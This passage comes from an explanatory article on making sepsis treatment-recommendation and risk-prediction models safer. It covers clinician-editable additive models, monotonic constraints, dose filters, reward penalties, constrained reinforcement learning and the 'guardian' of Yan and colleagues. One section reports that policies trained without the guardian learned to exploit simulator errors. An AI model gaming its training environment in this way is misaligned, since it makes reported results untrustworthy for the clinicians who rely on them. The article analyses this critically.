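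With both kinds of input, the models did well on the groups they came from. For predictions four hours ahead, their C-statistics ranged from 0.82 to 0.89. The C-statistic is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who starts the drug than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is chance. Boston models that used only the indicators also did well in Boston but were often no better than chance in Memphis. Adding indicators to the physiological inputs usually made Boston models perform worse in Memphis, and improved performance in only 2 of 24 comparisons. When the researchers moved Memphis models between the wards and intensive care of the same hospital system, adding indicators improved performance in 21 of 24 comparisons.

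The Boston models transferred best to other sites when the researchers trained them on both physiology and the indicators, then dropped the γ·*m* term when using them. During training, the indicators account for the part of the risk that comes from local habits, so the β weights reflect the biology more closely. For example, the Boston model trained on physiology alone learned an implausible relationship between MAP and risk, while the model trained with the indicators as well associated lower MAP with higher risk, as clinicians would expect.

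The researchers tried this method only after seeing their first results, and it helped less with models trained in Memphis, where the full model usually did best. Dropping a term also shifts the predicted probabilities, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them before acting on a threshold. The method requires a model made of separate terms, which rules out neural networks because they mix their inputs together and have no single term to remove.

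The problem is worse for a treatment recommender than for these prediction models. If it relies on signs that staff already suspect a problem, it will tend to recommend what they were about to do anyway, and it will be least useful for patients whose decline nobody has noticed.

### Why Sepsis Watch kept them

Duke University Hospital took the opposite approach with Sepsis Watch, a neural network that began estimating sepsis risk for its emergency patients in November 2018. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) explained that they deliberately included antibiotics and lactate measurements among the inputs because their earlier work had found that such records improved accuracy. This choice and that of the Boston and Memphis study suit different aims. Sepsis Watch doesn't recommend doses. A nurse reviews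 the patients it flags and phones a physician, who must confirm the need for treatment. Antibiotic and lactate records can reflect a clinician's suspicion of sepsis, which is useful for deciding which patients to review next.

Sepsis Watch also performed well at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio and found C-statistics between 0.906 and 0.960. This suggests that records of care can generalise, but the study's definition of sepsis weakens the evidence. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a preprint of the study, counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a blood culture, which is itself a sign that they suspected infection. The model could therefore score well partly by predicting what doctors would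 order.

Sendak and colleagues also warned of a feedback loop. An alert may prompt treatment for a patient who would never have developed sepsis, and a model retrained on that patient's record would learn from data that its own alert had influenced. The same problem would arise with a dose recommender whenever doctors followed its advice.

Some records of care carry information beyond a doctor's opinion. *Modeling of Usual Care*, an analysis of when doctors start vasopressors in sepsis, found that patients with low blood pressure were more likely to need the drug if they had already received a lot of fluid. A model without that input would miss an important warning because it could not distinguish low pressure after two litres of fluid from low pressure before any. One way to identify such inputs is to ask whether they would still be informative if staff had acted at random. Fluid given at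 random would still be in the patient's body, but a randomly ordered test would reveal nothing until the result came back. By this standard, a vasopressor recommender should keep the current dose as an input.

### Curves that clinicians can read and redraw

Developers can also keep an input and inspect what the model has learned from it. This is easiest in a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve:

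$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here *y* is the outcome, *f*<sub>j</sub> is the curve for input *x*<sub>j</sub>, and *g* converts a probability into log odds so that the contributions can be added. If a patient's total is −2, the predicted risk of death is 12 percent. A fever that adds one point raises the risk to 27 percent.

Caruana and colleagues fitted such a model, with a few extra terms for pairs of inputs, to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, 11 percent of whom died. Its C-statistic was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. One of its curves showed asthma lowering the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. But the model was meant to help decide who could safely stay out of hospital, and using it that way could have denied patients with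 asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

Researchers had seen the same pattern in the 1990s, in a program that learned readable rules. Their neural networks were more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. With an additive model, a clinician can remove the asthma curve by setting it to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Developers centre each curve on zero across the training patients, so removing one does not bias the model's predictions.

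Deleting asthma from the inputs and retraining would not have the same effect. Caruana and colleagues noted that retraining would change the curves for the remaining inputs correlated with asthma. Chronic lung disease also appeared to lower risk in their model, perhaps for the same reason, and its curve could then include some of the asthma effect.

Whether a curve needs repair depends on its use. In a talk, Caruana (2022) described the unedited pneumonia model as good for health insurers but unsafe for treatment decisions. The model predicts what will happen under usual care, which is what an insurer wants to know, but a doctor needs to know what will happen if that care changes.

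*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets clinicians edit the curves on screen. A physician on the team used it to repair a model trained on data from 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis. Among children with low blood pressure for their age, the predicted risk fell as pressure dropped further, so the physician raised that end of the curve. Many of the extreme readings were probably errors, so the edit would cause some false alarms, but the physician considered a missed case worse.

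That is reasonable for an alert, but in a vasopressor recommender the same edit could lead to an unnecessary dose when a blood pressure cuff is faulty.

Overall accuracy is a poor check on edits like these because a harmful edit to a small group may barely change it. Removing an implausible drop in pneumonia risk after age 100 lowered accuracy across 5,000 patients by only 0.0004, but it put two of the 28 affected patients in the wrong category. GAM Changer therefore also shows accuracy for the affected patients alone.

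### Forcing a prediction to rise or fall

Many accurate models have no separate curves to edit. Developers can instead impose a monotonic constraint, which makes the model respond to an input in one direction only. For instance, if cancer stage rises and nothing else changes, the predicted risk cannot fall.

The method is common in models that combine many small decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits patients into groups, and training normally picks the split that best fits the data. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), which examines these models in lending, describes two popular software packages that add the constraint by restricting which splits a tree may use and bounding the predictions at the ends of its branches.

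Constraints can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of five clinicians to place nine constraints on a model of ten-year survival after prostate cancer treatment. When trained on 68,345 patients, the models with and without constraints both had a C-statistic of 0.77. When trained on only 100 or 200 patients, the constrained model was more accurate, because the clinicians' knowledge made up for the lack of data.

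Because a model with a reversed effect can be as accurate as one without it, ordinary tests can also miss the reversal. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 435 patients from a British bladder cancer trial. The cancer had returned in 45 percent of patients with the earliest stage but only 28 percent of those with the next, possibly because patients with worse disease received stronger treatment. The researchers worsened one feature at a time in each patient's data and checked whether the predicted risk fell. When they raised the tumour stage, it fell in 74 percent of cases. Adding seven constraints eliminated these reversals and changed the C-statistic only from 0.718 to 0.723.

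The constrained model still had not learned that advanced cancer is dangerous. The data pushed the prediction down as tumour stage rose, but the constraint kept it from falling, so the prediction barely changed with stage. Tumour stage dropped to 17th of 18 inputs in importance. Abbas and colleagues acknowledged that the constraint "silences" such features and argued that having no effect is safer than having a reversed one. That is fair, but a doctor who sees tumour stage on the list of inputs may assume that the prediction takes it into account.

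These models predict risk, and it is harder to state a sound constraint for a dose. A rule that higher blood pressure means a lower vasopressor dose makes sense only for patients on the same current dose. A patient with a MAP of 75 on a high dose may need to stay on it, while one with the same MAP on no vasopressor needs none. Some relationships also change direction. In Wang and colleagues' sepsis model, both very slow and very fast breathing raised the risk, so constraining the relationship to a single direction would have removed one of the two warnings.

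### Dose bands and lists of permitted actions

The dose bands are the first restriction on what a model may recommend. If the highest vasopressor option is 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the model cannot recommend 7.86, however unusual its inputs. The drawback is the wide gap between the top dose and the next one down, which contributed to the jumps in dose that Jia and colleagues counted.

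Narrower bands would close the gap but leave less evidence for each dose. The AI Clinician's 17,083 admissions supply at most 18 decision steps each. If these steps were spread evenly over the 750 states, each state would have at most about 410, or 16 for each of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Ten levels of each treatment would make 100 combinations with at most about four steps each, fewer than the five that the developers required.

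Real records are less even than this. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) uses sepsis data that also has 25 options. Clinicians chose the most common option 27.1 percent of the time and the least common 1.9 percent. According to the paper, a model trained on such data may recommend treatment that is not intensive enough.

A list of permitted actions makes the menu depend on the patient. Clinicians can write one from medical knowledge, for example by forbidding the top vasopressor dose when MAP is above 95. They can also narrow the whole task to one choice, such as whether to start a second drug, vasopressin, now or wait. Alternatively, developers can derive the list from past records by permitting only what clinicians have done often enough in similar patients:

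$$A(s)=\{a:\,n(s,a)\geq n_{\min}\},\qquad \pi(s)=\arg\max_{a\in A(s)}Q(s,a)$$

*n*(*s*,*a*) is the number of times clinicians took action *a* in state *s*, and *n*<sub>min</sub> is the minimum that developers choose. *A*(*s*) is the resulting list, from which the policy π picks the action with the highest value *Q*. Training should use the same lists to estimate the value of later steps, as in the earlier example of the forbidden maximum dose.

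### Counting past doses in one state

Suppose the records contain 200 decision steps in one state, all with the same amount of fluid. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity a dose's value is the share of patients who survived after receiving it. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval, a range of true survival rates that fit the data reasonably well.

| Vasopressor dose | Times used | Survived | Survival rate | 95% interval |
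|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 72 | 75% | 65–83% |
| 0.04 | 61 | 47 | 77% | 65–86% |
| 0.135 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 63–90% |
| 0.27 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 40–89% |
| 0.786 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 44–100% |

With no minimum, the model recommends a dose of 0.786, because all three patients who received it lived. If the true survival rate were 70 percent, all three would still survive about a third of the time. Small samples produce the most extreme results, so a model that always picks the highest estimate tends to pick rarely used doses.

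Requiring each dose to have been used at least five times, as in the AI Clinician, removes the top dose, and the model then recommends 0.135. Raising the minimum to 50 leaves only 0 and 0.04, and the model recommends 0.04. The recommendation therefore depends on the minimum chosen, and the intervals for 0.04 and 0.135 overlap too much to tell from these records which dose is better.

A fixed minimum count also allows rarer treatments in states with more recorded steps. Five uses are 2.5 percent of 200 steps but 0.25 percent of 2,000. This helps explain why the AI Clinician could still recommend treatments that clinicians rarely chose. Developers could require a minimum share of uses as well as a minimum count.

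A dose that passes the filter can still be wrong for the patient. Suppose all 30 patients who received 0.135 were already on that dose, while the current patient is on no vasopressor. The table's 30 cases would then include no precedent for starting the drug at 0.135.

The quality of the grouping therefore matters as much as the count. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reports that states containing dissimilar patients biased policies towards inaction. It reduced the problem by grouping patients with more weight on the features most closely related to treatments and outcomes. Poor grouping may be a particular problem for high doses. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) found that clinicians gave large volumes of fluid in a wider variety of states than small volumes, so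 past uses of a large volume may include few patients like the present one.

Filtering by past use also copies the habits of the clinicians in the records. If a hospital usually starts vasopressors too late, its data will contain few early starts, and the filter may remove the better option because it cannot distinguish a rare good decision from a rare mistake. High doses are especially likely to be removed because few patients need them. In the example, a minimum of 50 would leave a patient whose blood pressure was collapsing with only two options, no dose or a dose of 0.04.

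Comparing the model with clinicians will not reveal mistakes that both make. The policies in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces* agreed with clinicians about as often as clinicians agreed with one another, which is reassuring only if the clinicians' usual practice is good.

The method in the 2021 study of uncertainty is a partial remedy. It sorts the doses for each state into accepted, rejected and unobserved, and gives the clinician a range of acceptable doses instead of a single one. The clinician can then see whether a dose was left out because patients did badly on it or because the records contain too little evidence. However, the method judges each dose separately, so it can allow a sequence of common doses that no patient has ever received in full. Preventing this requires a limit on entire treatment sequences.

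## Penalties and constraints in the training objective

A list of permitted treatments applies to each dose separately, while a model's training objective covers a whole course of treatment, because the model learns to maximise the total reward over all decision steps. Developers can discourage harm by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward each time the model does something they have defined as unsafe. Alternatively, they can set a limit on expected harm, called a constraint, and let the training software find the penalty that keeps the model within it.

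### Four unsafe scenarios for the AI Clinician

Paul Festor and colleagues used a penalty when they retrained the AI Clinician because Yan Jia had pointed out that the original system had no fixed rules against obviously dangerous decisions. Festor and Matthieu Komorowski gave this reason in *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post, where they compared such decisions to a self-driving car reversing into a wall.

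The clinicians on the team drew on their own experience and the medical literature to choose four scenarios, which cover too little and too much of each treatment. Two scenarios use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is. Both pressures in the table are in mmHg, and the last two columns give the number of decision points in the hospital records.

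| Scenario | Patient | Unsafe choice | Decision points with such a patient | Clinicians' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Highest vasopressor band, above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or lower and CVP 5 or lower | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
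| D | MAP 75 or higher, CVP 15 or higher, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid band, above 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Any such threshold is partly arbitrary, since leaving a patient untreated counts as unsafe at a MAP of 54 but not at 56. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison between clinicians and the original AI Clinician over a range of blood pressure thresholds. The model made fewer unsafe choices than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, and there was no significant difference in C. The statistical test treated every decision as independent, but successive decisions about one patient are closely related, so the differences are less certain than they appear.

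### How a 30-point penalty changes a recommendation

Festor and colleagues kept the original reward for survival and subtracted 30 points at every step in the training records where a clinician had made one of the unsafe choices. They then retrained the model with Q-learning, a method that updates the value of each action directly from recorded steps. They found by trial and error that a 30-point penalty was needed to change the policy.

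The rewards for survival and death differ by 200 points, so one penalty is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point fall in the chance of survival. The penalty is part of the reward and therefore directly affects the value estimates, whereas Jia and colleagues' penalty on sudden dose changes was a term in the loss function.

Suppose that in one of the 750 states, no treatment has a value of 60 and a low dose of vasopressor has a value of 45. If every untreated patient recorded in that state had a MAP below 55, the penalty lowers the value of no treatment to 30, and the model switches to the low dose. But blood pressures vary within a state, and if only 40 percent of the untreated patients had a MAP below 55, the average penalty is 12 points. The value of no treatment then falls only to 48, and the model still recommends it to everyone in the state, including a patient with a MAP of 50.

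### What the penalty achieved

| | Unsafe choices | Share of 984,269 decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Penalised AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% |

Festor and colleagues emphasised that the penalised model made 12 percent fewer unsafe choices than clinicians. The model without the penalty had already achieved more than half of that reduction. Adding the penalty reduced unsafe choices by a further 1,150, or about 6 percent.

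That is a small effect for a control aimed at decisions the team considered obviously dangerous. Averaging within states probably explains part of it, and in some states the unsafe choice may have outscored the alternatives by more than 30 points. A larger penalty might have removed more of these choices, but it would also have given the four definitions more weight relative to survival. A simple filter at the bedside could catch every remaining case, because the definitions use only readings and doses the software already has.

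Nearly three quarters of the clinicians' unsafe choices fell under scenario A, in which low blood pressure is left untreated. The penalised model recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than the original did, and Festor and colleagues thought this might be a response to scenarios A and C.

### When an "unsafe" choice is the right one

In their blog post, Festor and Komorowski called the chosen scenarios "unquestionably dangerous", but in the research paper, Festor and colleagues thought it likely that clinicians had made some of these choices knowingly and for good reasons. For example, doctors may use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal when arteries in the brain go into spasm after bleeding around it. Some patients with a head injury also need high blood pressure. The researchers had tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had been limited or withdrawn,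 but they expected that the data still included some people at the end of life whose low blood pressure was deliberately left untreated.

They also trained a separate model to predict when clinicians would make each unsafe choice. In scenario A, the choice was more common for patients with less organ failure, lower lactate and no sedation, so clinicians may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. In scenario B, it was more common for sicker patients, whom staff may have left on a high dose by mistake after their blood pressure recovered. Scenario B therefore looks more like error, but scenario A, which accounts for most of the unsafe choices, may often reflect clinical judgement.

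Penalizing a justified choice during training teaches the model that the choice was harmful, and the model cannot learn the exception if its inputs omit the reason for it. The researchers could not reliably estimate outcomes after safe and unsafe choices from the records, so they did not compare them. The 6 percent reduction shows that the model followed the team's definitions more closely, but not how much harm it would prevent.

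### Whether safety cost any performance

Festor and colleagues concluded that they had improved safety without substantially reducing performance. They based this on an off-policy evaluation that estimated a value of 99.5 for the original model, 90 for the penalised model and 0 for the clinicians.

The two models' values are on different scales because the researchers scored the original with the survival reward alone and the penalised version with the survival reward minus 30 points for each unsafe choice. They acknowledged that this would lower the second value. A rough calculation suggests that the penalties could account for the whole 9.5-point gap. If the penalised model makes an unsafe choice at 1.92 percent of decision points and a patient has 18 decision points, that patient incurs 0.35 penalties on average, which lowers the value by about 10 points.

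The policy might therefore have lost no expected survival. It might also have lost some, because the calculation assumes that unsafe choices would be as common in the evaluation as in the records. Festor and colleagues could have settled this by scoring both policies on survival alone and reporting unsafe choices separately.

The size of the values is another reason for caution. On a scale from −100 to +100, and ignoring γ, a value of 99.5 means that more than 99 percent of patients survive, while the clinicians' value of 0 means that half do. No treatment for sepsis comes close to 99 percent survival, so these estimates are a poor guide to how many patients either policy would save.

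### Setting a limit instead of a price

By choosing 30 points, Festor and colleagues set a price for each unsafe choice, but they did not state how many such choices would be acceptable. A constrained Markov decision process starts from that number. A Markov decision process is the mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The constrained version adds a cost for harm and a limit on its total:

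$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\leq d$$

At step *t*, the policy π chooses action *a*<sub>t</sub> in state *s*<sub>t</sub>, which produces a reward *r* and a cost *c*. The cost might be 1 for an unsafe choice and 0 otherwise. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all patients and the ways their illness might develop, and *d* is the cost limit. Developers can include several costs, each with its own limit.

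Training software cannot simply discard every policy that exceeds the limit, because it improves one policy gradually and may start far above it. A common solution is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a penalty that adjusts itself. If *J*<sub>r</sub> is the policy's expected total reward and *J*<sub>c</sub> its expected total cost, the software alternates between two steps:

$$\text{improve }\pi\text{ to raise }J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi),\qquad\text{then set }\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

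λ rises when the cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty on harm, and falls when the cost is below the limit, though never below zero. The constant η sets how quickly λ changes.

In an invented example, the limit is 0.2 unsafe choices per patient, η is 10, and there are only three policies. The last three columns show each policy's reward minus λ times its cost.

| Policy | Reward | Unsafe choices per patient | λ = 0 | λ = 12 | λ = 15 |
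|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 80 | 0.5 | 80 | 74 | 72.5 |
| Moderate | 76 | 0.2 | 76 | 73.6 | 73 |
| Cautious | 60 | 0.05 | 60 | 59.4 | 59.25 |

Training begins with λ at zero, and the bold policy scores highest. That policy's cost is 0.3 above the limit, so λ rises by 3 each round. After four rounds λ is 12 and the bold policy still scores highest, but after the fifth round λ is 15 and the moderate policy scores higher. The moderate policy's cost is exactly at the limit, so λ stops changing.

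A fixed penalty of 30 would select the same policy here, but the developers would have had to find that value by trial and error. With a constraint, they can ask clinicians how much harm is tolerable, which is easier to discuss than how many unsafe choices a given gain in survival would justify.

The method does not always settle on one policy. Without the moderate policy, λ would rise until the cautious policy scored best. Because that policy is well below the limit, λ would then fall until the bold policy scored best again. The average cost over many rounds could be close to 0.2 even though the bold policy breaks the limit every time. If training stopped on a round that chose the bold policy, the developers would have an unsafe policy, so they need to measure the final policy's cost rather than rely on the average.

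The software uses the multiplier only during training, to choose the policy. At the bedside, nothing measures the cost or raises the penalty when a new group of patients fares worse than expected.

### An average limit can leave a few patients with all the harm

The constraint applies to the expected cost, which is an average over patients. Suppose the cost is the number of four-hour steps a patient spends with a MAP below 55, and the limit is 0.5. Two invented policies each treat 100 patients:

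- Under the first policy, 50 patients spend one step below 55 and the other 50 spend none.
- Under the second, five patients spend ten steps below 55 and the other 95 spend none.

Both policies produce 50 unsafe steps, an average of 0.5 per patient, so both meet the limit. But the second leaves five patients with dangerously low blood pressure for 40 hours each, which could easily kill them. If it also does slightly better for the other 95, it may have the higher total reward, in which case training will select it.

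The harm may also be concentrated in a particular group of patients. A policy could do badly for patients with a rare condition and still meet the limit on average harm, because they contribute little to the average. Developers could set separate limits for groups they know to be vulnerable, but only if the data identify those groups.

They could also limit the share of patients who suffer a given amount of harm. A rule that no more than 1 percent of patients may spend over two steps below 55 would accept the first policy and reject the second. Limiting the share of patients who ever fall below 55 would instead favour the second policy, because only 5 percent of its patients do so, compared with 50 percent under the first.

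### A guardian for unfamiliar treatment

A constraint can also limit how far a policy strays from the records. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, combined such a limit with limits on patients' oxygen and urine output. They trained their policy as follows:

1. They took the records of 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-III, the Boston database behind the AI Clinician, and divided them into four-hour steps. Their policy can choose any amount of fluid and any vasopressor dose within a continuous range, so it avoids the wide gaps between dose bands.
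2. They built a classifier, the guardian, that looks at a patient's state and a proposed dose together. It estimates how many similar pairs the records contain and gives a mark of 1 to any pair that is too unfamiliar. The researchers set the threshold so that a chosen small share of the recorded pairs would themselves receive a mark.
3. They built a simulator of patients. Given a state and a dose, it finds the most similar cases in the records and uses what happened to those patients to predict what comes next.
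4. They defined two costs for physiological harm. One applies when blood oxygen saturation falls below 92 percent and the other when urine output falls below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, a sign that the kidneys may be failing.
5. They trained the policy in the simulator. The reward was higher when the SOFA score for organ failure was lower, and separate limits applied to the expected total of guardian marks and to each physiological cost. Instead of a Lagrange multiplier, they used constrained policy optimisation, a method that checks each update to the policy against the limits.

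The guardian addresses cases where common doses add up to an unfamiliar treatment. Suppose a policy recommends a fairly large but common volume of fluid at every step, until the patient has received more in total than anyone in the records. Conservative Q-learning, an established method that lowers the value of doses clinicians rarely gave, may not penalize these doses, because each one was common. The guardian marks the patient's state as unfamiliar, and the constraint counts that mark against the whole policy.

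The choice of inputs is a serious weakness. The researchers kept time-varying measurements that correlated with the SOFA score, and added age, sex and whether the patient had been readmitted. The 13 inputs include oxygen levels, urine output and total fluid received. They don't include blood pressure or the current vasopressor dose, even though the model recommends doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure.

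### What the guardian's guarantee assumes

Yan and colleagues proved that a policy within the limit on marks will probably keep patients in familiar states. Limiting the average number of marks per patient also limits the share of patients who have any, because each of those patients has at least one. If the average is 0.05, for example, at most 5 percent of patients can have any marks.

The factor γ complicates this by making later marks count for less. The argument works only if γ is close to 1 and the guarantee covers a limited number of steps. It also depends on several assumptions:

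- The records must contain a minimum density of cases everywhere in the familiar region. The researchers described this as a strong assumption in general, but a reasonable one when a model learns only from past records.
- The simulator must be accurate, because the training software counts marks for simulated patients and not real ones. The researchers called their argument for this step "heuristic" and relied on the simulator being most accurate in familiar territory. The reasoning is partly circular, since they also use the simulator to show that patients will stay there.
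- The proof is about a guardian built from polynomials. That version is slow to compute for large datasets, so the experiments used a different one, based on local density.

Even if all of this holds, the guarantee is only that the treatment is familiar. Like a filter based on past use, the guardian accepts harmful treatment if clinicians gave it often, so the researchers added limits on oxygen and urine output.

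Those limits also have a weakness, because the policy controls only fluids and vasopressors. It can't change the ventilator settings or the oxygen supply, so it can affect oxygen saturation only indirectly, for instance by avoiding fluid that would collect in the lungs.

### Estimated results with and without the guardian

Unlike Jia and colleagues, Yan and colleagues tested their two controls more or less separately, by training four versions in the same simulator. The versions without limits used a related but different training method.

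| Training | Agreement with clinicians' doses | Average change in vasopressor dose between steps | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither control | Below 0.1% | 48.1 | Could not be estimated |
| Physiological limits only | Below 0.1% | 50.5 | Could not be estimated |
| Guardian only | 57% | 1.24 | 2.3% |
| Both | 55% | 4.34 | 1.4% |
| Clinicians | – | 4.34 | 6.3% |

Without the guardian, the policies almost never agreed with clinicians and changed vasopressor doses more than ten times as sharply. They had learned to exploit the simulator in regions where little evidence supported its predictions. The physiological limits did not stop them, because the software measured violations using those same unreliable predictions. With both the guardian and the limits, the average dose change matched the clinicians', though that average could still hide a few large jumps among many small changes.

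The policy with both controls had 78 percent fewer estimated deaths than clinicians and a 51 percent higher reward. These estimates are for simulated patients, and the simulator is the same type of nearest-neighbour model as the one in which the policy trained, so any error that the policy learned to exploit would also inflate its test results. The estimate counts only deaths within the simulated period of about three days, which helps explain why estimated mortality under clinicians is so low for intensive-care patients with sepsis.

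In this study, most of the improvement seems to have come from the guardian rather than the physiological limits. Compared with clinicians, the policy with both controls reduced steps with low urine output by 19.6 percent, and the policy with the guardian alone reduced them by 19.0 percent. The policy with both controls reduced steps with low oxygen by 49.8 percent, while conservative Q-learning with a guardian but no oxygen limit reduced them by 59.4 percent.

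### Why a guardian is not a shield

Yan and colleagues distinguish their guardian, an internal control that acts only during training, from a shield, which can check each action while the system is in use. The guardian narrows the choice of policies and gives a probability that a whole course of treatment will stay within the range of the training data.

A clinician can reject a recommendation in real time, and an infusion pump can block a rate above its limit, so the researchers went too far in arguing that medicine needs the second approach because real-time corrections are not feasible. Their argument is more convincing for a fully automatic correction, because blocking a vasopressor dose does not determine what to give instead.

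A hospital could also keep the guardian running at the bedside, which would help most with patients the guarantee does not cover. The guarantee applies to patients who start out like those in the data, so someone who arrives with a very unusual combination of readings is outside it before the first recommendation.

### How researchers wrote safety costs in 2026

Two papers from June 2026 developed these methods further. They have the same lead authors, and four members of their team also worked on the guardian, so the three papers are successive work by one group rather than independent confirmation.

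Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, created a benchmark, a standard set of simulated patients on which researchers can compare treatment policies. Each patient has a separate simulator, which combines simple equations for the body's responses with a neural network fitted to that patient's record. For sepsis, the safety cost is the number of limits that a patient breaches at once:

$$c=\mathbb{1}[\text{vasopressor}\geq\bar v]+\mathbb{1}[\text{lactate}\geq4]+\mathbb{1}[\text{oxygen saturation}\leq88\%]$$

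Here lactate is in mmol/L, and *v̄* is a maximum vasopressor dose. The formula is easy to read but ignores severity. A lactate of 4.1 counts the same as one of 12, so the constraint provides no incentive to lower lactate from 12 to 5.

The benchmark's second task, acute hypotension (a sudden fall in blood pressure), has graded costs. It uses an artificial dataset modelled on hospital records.

| Risk | When the cost begins | How it grows |
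|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | MAP above 85 mmHg | 1 for every 10 mmHg, up to 2 |
| Poor circulation | Lactate above 2 mmol/L | 1 for every 2 mmol/L, up to 2 |
| Kidney injury | Urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour | With the shortfall, up to 1 |
| Low oxygen | Arterial oxygen pressure below 60 mmHg | With the shortfall, up to 1 |

A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty during training to keep the average total at or below 0.8. A patient whose only problem was a MAP of 93 or a lactate of 3.6 would be exactly at that limit.

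This task has no separate penalty for low blood pressure, the condition under treatment. The reward covers it instead, with full credit for a MAP between 65 and 80 and less outside that range. A policy can therefore offset low pressure with reward earned elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues trained one policy for all patients and tested it on ten new ones, it kept MAP at 65 or above only 53 percent of the time. A policy trained on each patient's own simulator, and free to choose when to adjust treatment, did so 96 percent of the time. No hospital could have such a simulator for a newly arrived patient, and the researchers present the 96 percent figure as an upper bound.

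In the sepsis results, the average hides harm to a few patients. A single policy for all 70 test patients kept lactate below 4 for an average of 89 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between patients. Since nobody can exceed 100 percent, a spread that wide is possible only if most patients were nearly always below the limit and a few were nearly always above it. The figures imply that at least four patients spent at least 80 percent of the time above the limit. The policies trained on individual simulators averaged 97 percent for the same patients, so better treatment could have avoided some of that harm in the simulation.

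How well a safety cost works also depends on the simulator. MedGym's sepsis simulation does not model blood pressure. In its built-in equations, a vasopressor raises lactate and reduces urine output, and the reward subtracts further points for using it, so any benefit must come from the neural network's corrections. Fluid improves oxygen, lactate and urine output in those equations, and no safety cost covers fluid overload. A policy could therefore meet every limit while making the mistake that Festor and colleagues described in scenario D. Wang and colleagues cautioned that MedGym is a tool for comparing algorithms, not a validated way to predict treatment effects.

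### Safety between one decision and the next

The second paper is about harm that develops between decisions. A patient can be within every limit at noon and at four o'clock but not at two. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, replaced the limit on average cost with a limit on probability:

$$\Pr\{\text{the patient is within the safety limit at every moment}\}\geq1-\alpha$$

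If α is 5 percent, at least 95 percent of treatment courses must stay within the limit from start to finish. This restricts how many patients are harmed, but a brief breach counts the same as a long one.

The software cannot check every moment, so the method adds a safety margin at each decision. If the lactate limit is 8.5 and lactate might rise by 1 before the next decision, the patient's lactate must be 7.5 or below now. The margin needs to be larger when the wait is longer. The proof divides the permitted risk among the decisions. With eight decisions and an α of 5 percent, the probability that the margin fails at any given decision can be no more than about 0.3 percent. The experiments, however, used one constant margin, because a margin that varied with the patient and the waiting time made training unstable.

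Tests of the method used a simulator of a single patient with sepsis and allowed eight decisions. Each policy ran 500 times. The table shows the percentage of safe runs for policies that chose when to make the next decision and for policies that made decisions at equal intervals.

| Training method | Chosen timing | Equal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 100% | 0.6% |
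| A projection-based version of it | 99.6% | 4.6% |
| Soft actor-critic, unconstrained | 25.8% | 0% |
| Trust-region method, unconstrained | 3.2% | 0.2% |

With flexible timing, the constraint made treatment much safer without reducing its benefit. The first constrained policy had an average SOFA score of 7.85, compared with 8.92 and 8.59 for the two unconstrained policies with flexible timing (lower is better). With equal intervals, the constrained policies were almost as unsafe as the unconstrained ones. Training under a constraint therefore does not ensure that the policy meets it, even for the one simulated patient used in training.

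Wang and colleagues measured safety only from 20 hours onwards, so a run with an earlier breach could still count as safe. Their lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/L was also lenient. Doctors consider lactate above 2 abnormal, and patients with levels above 4 are much more likely to die. The policy with the perfect safety score had an average lactate of 6.2, well above the limit of 4 that the same lead authors used in MedGym. The researchers acknowledged that their limit was permissive and said that future work should test others with critical-care specialists.

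## Fixed limits and second checks outside the model

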